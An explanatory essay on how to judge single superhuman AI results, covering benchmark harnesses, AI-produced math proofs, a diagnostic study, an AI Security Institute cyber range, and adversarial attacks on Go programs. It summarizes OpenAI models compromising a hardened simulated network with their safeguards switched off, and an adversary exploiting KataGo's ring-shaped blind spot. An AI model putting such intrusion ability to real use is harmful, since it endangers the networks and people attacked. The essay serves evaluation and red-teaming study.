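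Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark are not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

That headline's claim is doubtful, though, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% is a leaderboard score. With the same harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the leaderboard's games. If the new settings had nearly tripled the 7.8% too, Sol would have scored about 22%, below Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to a similar mismatch in the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. With the Standard harness for both, Astra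 scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain.

The harness can affect scores more than reasoning effort does. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. NVIDIA (2026) reported an even larger jump in August, from 30% to 100%, when it ran Claude Opus 5 inside NVIDIA's own agent system. Opus 5 shouldn't be expected to score 100% without that system.

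The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. A person playing a game remembers why they made the last move, so a model without that memory has a handicap that no human tester had. A harness that lets the model write and run code gives it an unfair advantage, since the testers had neither a computer nor a notepad. The Standard harness is better for comparing how models perform under one set of conditions, but it is not neutral if only some developers train their models to rely on stored reasoning.

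ARC Prize doesn't regard a top score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

### Physics up to 1911

Demis Hassabis's "Einstein test" also requires ideas that are new to the system. A model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

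The date is a good choice because by 1911 physicists had special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, but nobody had a good explanation. A grader could check the answer numerically, since the right theory gives Mercury's 43 arcseconds and predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Einstein calculated in 1911.

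Success would be strong evidence that the model can invent, provided nothing from after 1911 had leaked in. Leaks are hard to prevent. An old book may have a modern preface, and the people who write questions or grade answers during training know what was discovered later. The request could also reveal the theory, for instance by asking what follows if matter curves space and time.

The answer can also leak in more subtly, when a person selects among the model's outputs. If the model produces 10,000 theories and a physicist picks the one that matches Einstein's, the physicist has supplied part of the discovery. The model should have to choose its own final answer, using only evidence available in 1911, such as Mercury's orbit.

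A failure would be much harder to interpret, because almost every physicist of the time failed the test too. Also, far less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a modern model, so a model trained on it might be too weak to do physics at all, even if the same training method works well with modern data.

Testers could learn more from a failure by adding easier discoveries from the following years, such as Bragg's law of how crystals scatter X-rays (1912) and Bohr's model of the atom (1913). An AI system that found both but missed general relativity would show some inventive ability and an approximate limit to it. One that found neither might have failed only because it had learned too little physics.

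Even a clean success would be one result in one science. To learn whether the ability is general, testers would have to repeat the exercise with other cutoff dates and in fields such as chemistry, biology and economics, and count the discoveries the models missed as well as those they made.

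## Judging a single superhuman result

Most news about AI is about a single result, such as a theorem, a diagnosis score or a break-in. The company that built the system usually decides which successes to announce.

In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) explains in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had found existing answers on the internet. The result was therefore evidence of good searching, not of original mathematics. Readers can ask six questions about a headline result to avoid this kind of mistake.

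| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| How many attempts were there, and on how many problems? | One success in one attempt is much better evidence of reliability than one in 5,000 |
| Who chose the problem, and when? | A company that chooses after seeing the results can always choose a success |
| What did people contribute? | Some of the ability may be theirs |
| What did it cost? | A large bill often means many failed attempts |
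| Who or what checked it? | The check may cover only part of the claim, or miss that the answer is old |
| Has anyone repeated it? | A lucky run is hard to repeat |

### How an unreliable system gives a certain result

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, and a verifier accepts every correct proof and rejects every wrong one. In 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Another model might prove the same theorem 99.3% of the time on its first attempt. Each model would almost certainly produce a correct proof to publish, and nobody could tell from that proof alone which model was reliable.

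Without a verifier, the first model is nearly useless. It still writes about five correct proofs on average, but they are mixed with about 4,995 wrong ones, so a proof picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being correct. The model's own confidence may not help. The Sociable reported that in First Proof, an early 2026 test with ten research problems, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

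An imperfect verifier may not be enough either. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts all correct proofs but also a share *f* of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted proof is correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Chance of success per attempt | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong proofs | Verifier accepts 0.01% of wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
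| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

A reviewer who misses one error in a hundred is reliable enough to check the stronger model's proofs but not the weaker model's, because the weaker model submits many more wrong proofs for every correct one.

The 99.3% also assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has some chance of success. If the proof requires an idea the model never comes up with, all 5,000 attempts will fail. A success found by search is therefore evidence of capability, but it leaves the success rate per attempt unknown.

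### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier, because proof checkers such as Lean are stricter than human referees. When the startup Axiom Math put the classification of finite simple groups into a form that a computer can check, it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean's language, but someone still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Suppose a careless programmer wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines "prime" to include every odd number. Lean will accept a trivial proof, since every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two odd numbers. In May 2026, Meta claimed in a paper to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks,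 but Quanta Magazine describes the work as riddled with errors. A few months later, experts accepted Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Checking a theorem's statement is usually much easier than checking its proof. One of OpenAI's October 2026 results showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a misleading definition.

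A checked theorem can also be narrower than the announced result. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a sphere that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such sphere, while the accompanying papers also include an argument that infinitely many exist. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, so the disproof is secure, but the claim that there are infinitely many needs a separate check.

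### Two AI proofs from the autumn of 2026

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture is a good example of a result that is certain but hard to interpret. In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst moment. The conjecture implies two other famous conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle.

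杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs") that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. People had already solved parts of the problem. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the two-dimensional case of local smoothing in 2019, and Wang and Zahl proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. The model's proof covers every dimension and relies on a newly constructed differential equation.

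Sogge chose the problem 35 years ago, so nobody designed it to suit a language model. But OpenAI chose which proofs to announce. The timeline doesn't show how many runs failed before 18 October, or how many equally famous conjectures the model tried without success. In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) described the company's lack of transparency as a continuing problem. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organize groups to study them.

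The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, concerns formulas whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value is always between 0 and 1. Roughly, it states that if the value of a fairly simple formula varies much, at least one input must have a noticeable effect on it. This would imply that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

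*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from Physical Superintelligence (PSI), gives more detail about the run behind the proof. PSI ran a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. The proof builds on ideas from several mathematicians, and four researchers had settled a special case in August. Those four read the new proof and wrote an exposition of it for other experts.

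It is less clear how much the model contributed. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know what role PSI's harness played. Running the same model without the harness, at the same cost, would help to answer that. Until then, the proof is evidence about the model and harness together.

Aaronson was also surprised that OpenAI hadn't included this conjecture in its large October release, and wrote "Surely they tried it". If OpenAI did try, the public never heard about the failure. Suppose five laboratories each have a 20% chance of proving a conjecture, and only a winner announces its attempt. The public will hear of a success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), even though each laboratory fails 80% of the time.

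For some results, the human contribution is in dispute. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed the announcement. The theorem is true whoever had the ideas, but anyone judging what the model could do alone needs to know where they came from. For other results, the division of labour is simpler. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI states that its system generated the mathematical arguments, while its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs.

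Outsiders have rerun the Lean check on OpenAI's result about the zeta function, which is further evidence that the theorem is true but not that the model could find it again. The work on VP ≠ VNP comes closer to a repeated discovery. This conjecture from the late 1970s, a relative of P ≠ NP, states that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof in November and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic's proof gives a slightly stronger bound, which suggests that the arguments differ. Success at two laboratories is less likely to be a fluke, though each may have made many attempts.

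Once a proof is public, the result is hard to retest fairly, because later models may have been trained on the proof. A tester would need a model that was trained before publication and has no internet access, or a new problem of similar difficulty.

### Success rates over whole sets of problems

Counting the failures is the best remedy for selective reporting. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers in 372 groups of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

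| Results | Problems tried | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results from the summer of 2026 | about 500, according to a rumour | 10 | 2% |
| October release, all results | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| October release, full solutions only | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |

The figure of 500 is hearsay that theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on in a social-media post, so the first row is much weaker evidence than the others.

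Solving 6% of a broad collection of open problems is extraordinary by human standards, but it also means failing to solve the other 94%. A reader who saw only the 372 results would learn nothing about those failures.

The rate depends heavily on the collection. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and Leech and colleagues note that the October rate is much lower. The rate can fall without the model getting worse. For example, a model that solves 45% of one set and 2% of a harder set five times as large will solve about 9% of the two together.

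A success rate is easier to interpret when outsiders wrote the list of problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has catalogued 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were unsolved when Epoch AI announced a benchmark based on them. No company can quietly drop its failures from a public list like this. But success rates on the unsolved problems aren't comparable from year to year, because models solve the easier ones first and the remaining ones are harder.

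Solutions also differ in importance, so Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* grades the open problems in another of its collections. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area, while a "breakthrough" would interest the median mathematician even outside their own field. Success rates should be reported separately for each grade, because thirty solid results can't replace one breakthrough.

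The average October result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have found most of them by running thousands of separate attempts per problem. If each problem got only one attempt, 9% is roughly the system's ordinary accuracy on the set, or pass@1.

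Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, not counting failures. If each of the 4,000 problems cost as much as a solved one, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 results. There were also expensive exceptions. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, running 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and the zeta function result didn't come from the standard procedure either.

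Some of the October results were checked more thoroughly than others. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". The true number of full solutions may therefore be somewhat lower than 234.

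In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure or the failure rate, so they couldn't judge whether the system was a step towards AGI or had no generality outside mathematics. His complaint about the failure rate goes too far, since OpenAI did give the number of problems attempted. His complaint about the procedure is fairer, because OpenAI released prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results. He is also right that success on problems whose solutions can be checked mechanically is weak evidence about performance on other problems.

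### A diagnostic system that outscored doctors

Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO reports success rates over many cases, so it avoids the main weakness of a single proof. The study does have problems with its cases and its comparison.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes the study, which *Science* published in October. MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked toward a diagnosis in simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

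| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials, which makes the comparison fairer than an earlier version. In the earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested 21 physicians without search engines or other outside help. The physicians got 20% of the cases right, against about 80% for MAI-DxO. The reference materials may explain part of the physicians' rise from 20% to 36%, although the cases and physicians could also have differed.

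Generalists are a reasonable comparison for a first consultation, but a hospital would usually send cases this hard to specialists, and the 83% doesn't show that the system beats them.

The simulation also removes some of the hardest parts of medicine. In the 2025 version, a language model held the case file and revealed each finding when the doctor or the AI asked for it. If the file had no result for a test, that model made up a plausible one. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them vaguely, refuse tests, and may get worse while waiting for results.

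The journal's cases are also highly selected. Doctors write them up when the diagnosis is difficult and instructive, so every patient has something worth finding. Suppose one patient in 1,000 at an ordinary clinic has a certain rare disease, and a system wrongly suspects it in 5% of the others. The system will raise about 50 false alarms for each real case. Testing it only on patients with rare diseases can't reveal this problem. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the AI's lead on them is smaller, at 33 points instead of 47.

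The study is good evidence that, on average, the system diagnoses written cases better than generalists do, but not yet that it can work unsupervised. At 83% accuracy, it gets about one in six hard cases wrong, and medicine has no equivalent of Lean to identify those errors at the time of diagnosis. The best next test would be a trial with real patients that counts missed diagnoses, unnecessary procedures and harm.

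### Repeated success on one network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on 1 December 2026. The institute reported that in every completed run, the two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

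A system that succeeds one time in a thousand would succeed three times in a row only once in a billion tries, so such a system can't have produced this result. The low cost is further evidence that the ability is dependable under these conditions.

More successful runs give stronger evidence that a superhuman result is reliable. At 95% confidence, five successes in five runs support a success rate of at least 55%, and 20 in 20 support at least 86%. It also matters whether the reported rate counts only completed runs. If ten runs finished successfully and five broke off early, the success rate among all 15 could be anywhere from 67% to 100%, depending on how those five would have ended. Leaving them out is fair if a server crashed, but not if the model got stuck.

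The conditions also favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. These conditions suit the institute's purpose of finding out what the models could do in the wrong hands, but they make the result a poor estimate of how often an attack on a real, actively defended company would succeed.

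All the runs also used the same network, and a model that breaks into it every time could still fail on another. Repeating the test on other networks, with active defenders and without the extra access, would show how much those conditions mattered.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

A system can succeed thousands of times and still have a serious weakness that nobody has looked for. The clearest example comes from Go, where programs have played better than the best people for about a decade.

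*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Because this copy did not learn during the training, the adversary could keep trying until it found a mistake that KataGo made repeatedly. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

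The adversary beat KataGo without playing good Go. Amateurs could beat the adversary easily, although they had no chance against KataGo in a normal game. The adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of its groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo kept evaluating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot.

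Ordinary games would rarely expose this weakness, because good players have no reason to build the positions that trigger it. Suppose such a position came up by chance in one game in 10,000. A tester who watched 1,000 ordinary games would have about a 90% chance of never seeing one (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but an opponent who knew the trick could create one in nearly every game.

The obvious defence is to train the program on the positions it misjudges. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others, then trained a new adversary against each defended program.

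| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the original attack, so a developer who tested only against that attack would have concluded the problem was solved. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped trap. The retrained programs had apparently learned to recognize particular examples without learning the general idea.

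KataGo was superhuman in the usual sense, since it played better than any person against ordinary opponents. The attack refutes only the stronger claim that it hardly ever plays worse than a person. These programs are old and play a single game, and language models learn differently, so the win rates can't be applied to them. But Go should have been easy to defend, because it has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games. A company whose system faces fraudsters or hackers should therefore pay people to look for failures, and test each repair with a new attack.

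### When one success is enough

A natural reply to these questions is that discovery needs only one success. Mathematicians accept a theorem no matter how many bad ideas its author had first, and scientists are known for their best work rather than their average work.

The reply is right when three conditions hold: someone needs only one good answer, failures do little harm, and checking is sound and cheap. Mathematics with Lean meets all three. The cost of the check matters more than it might seem. If an attempt costs *a*, a check costs *v* and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is

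(*a* + *v*) / *p*.

If a system succeeds in 0.1% of attempts and each attempt costs $1, checking every attempt by computer for one cent brings the cost per success to $1,010. If an expert has to read each attempt for $2,000, the cost per success rises to about $2 million. The same generator is therefore affordable in fields where checking is cheap and far too expensive in fields where it isn't. Drug discovery often falls in between, because a computer can suggest thousands of molecules cheaply, but only laboratory work and clinical trials can show which ones help patients.

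A single success may also fail to give people the understanding of the result that they want. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, with a Lean certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Although the theorem was settled, the work of explaining it had hardly begun. TechSpot reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research.

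A single superhuman result isn't enough to judge a system for work in which every case needs an answer. A hospital can't collect 5,000 diagnoses for one patient and keep the correct one, because nobody knows yet which one that is. It needs to know the system's success rate on its own cases, and a brilliant result elsewhere is very little evidence of that. A research laboratory planning next year's work also needs a success rate, since one proof doesn't show how many of its next 20 problems the system will solve.

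Security is the exception, because a system's best performance matters even to people who never chose to use it. An attacker can fail against 99 companies and still profit from the hundredth, and the break-in confirms that the attack worked. A bank planning its defenses should therefore take even one credible success seriously. But before using the same model to guard its network, the bank needs to know how often the model misses an attack.
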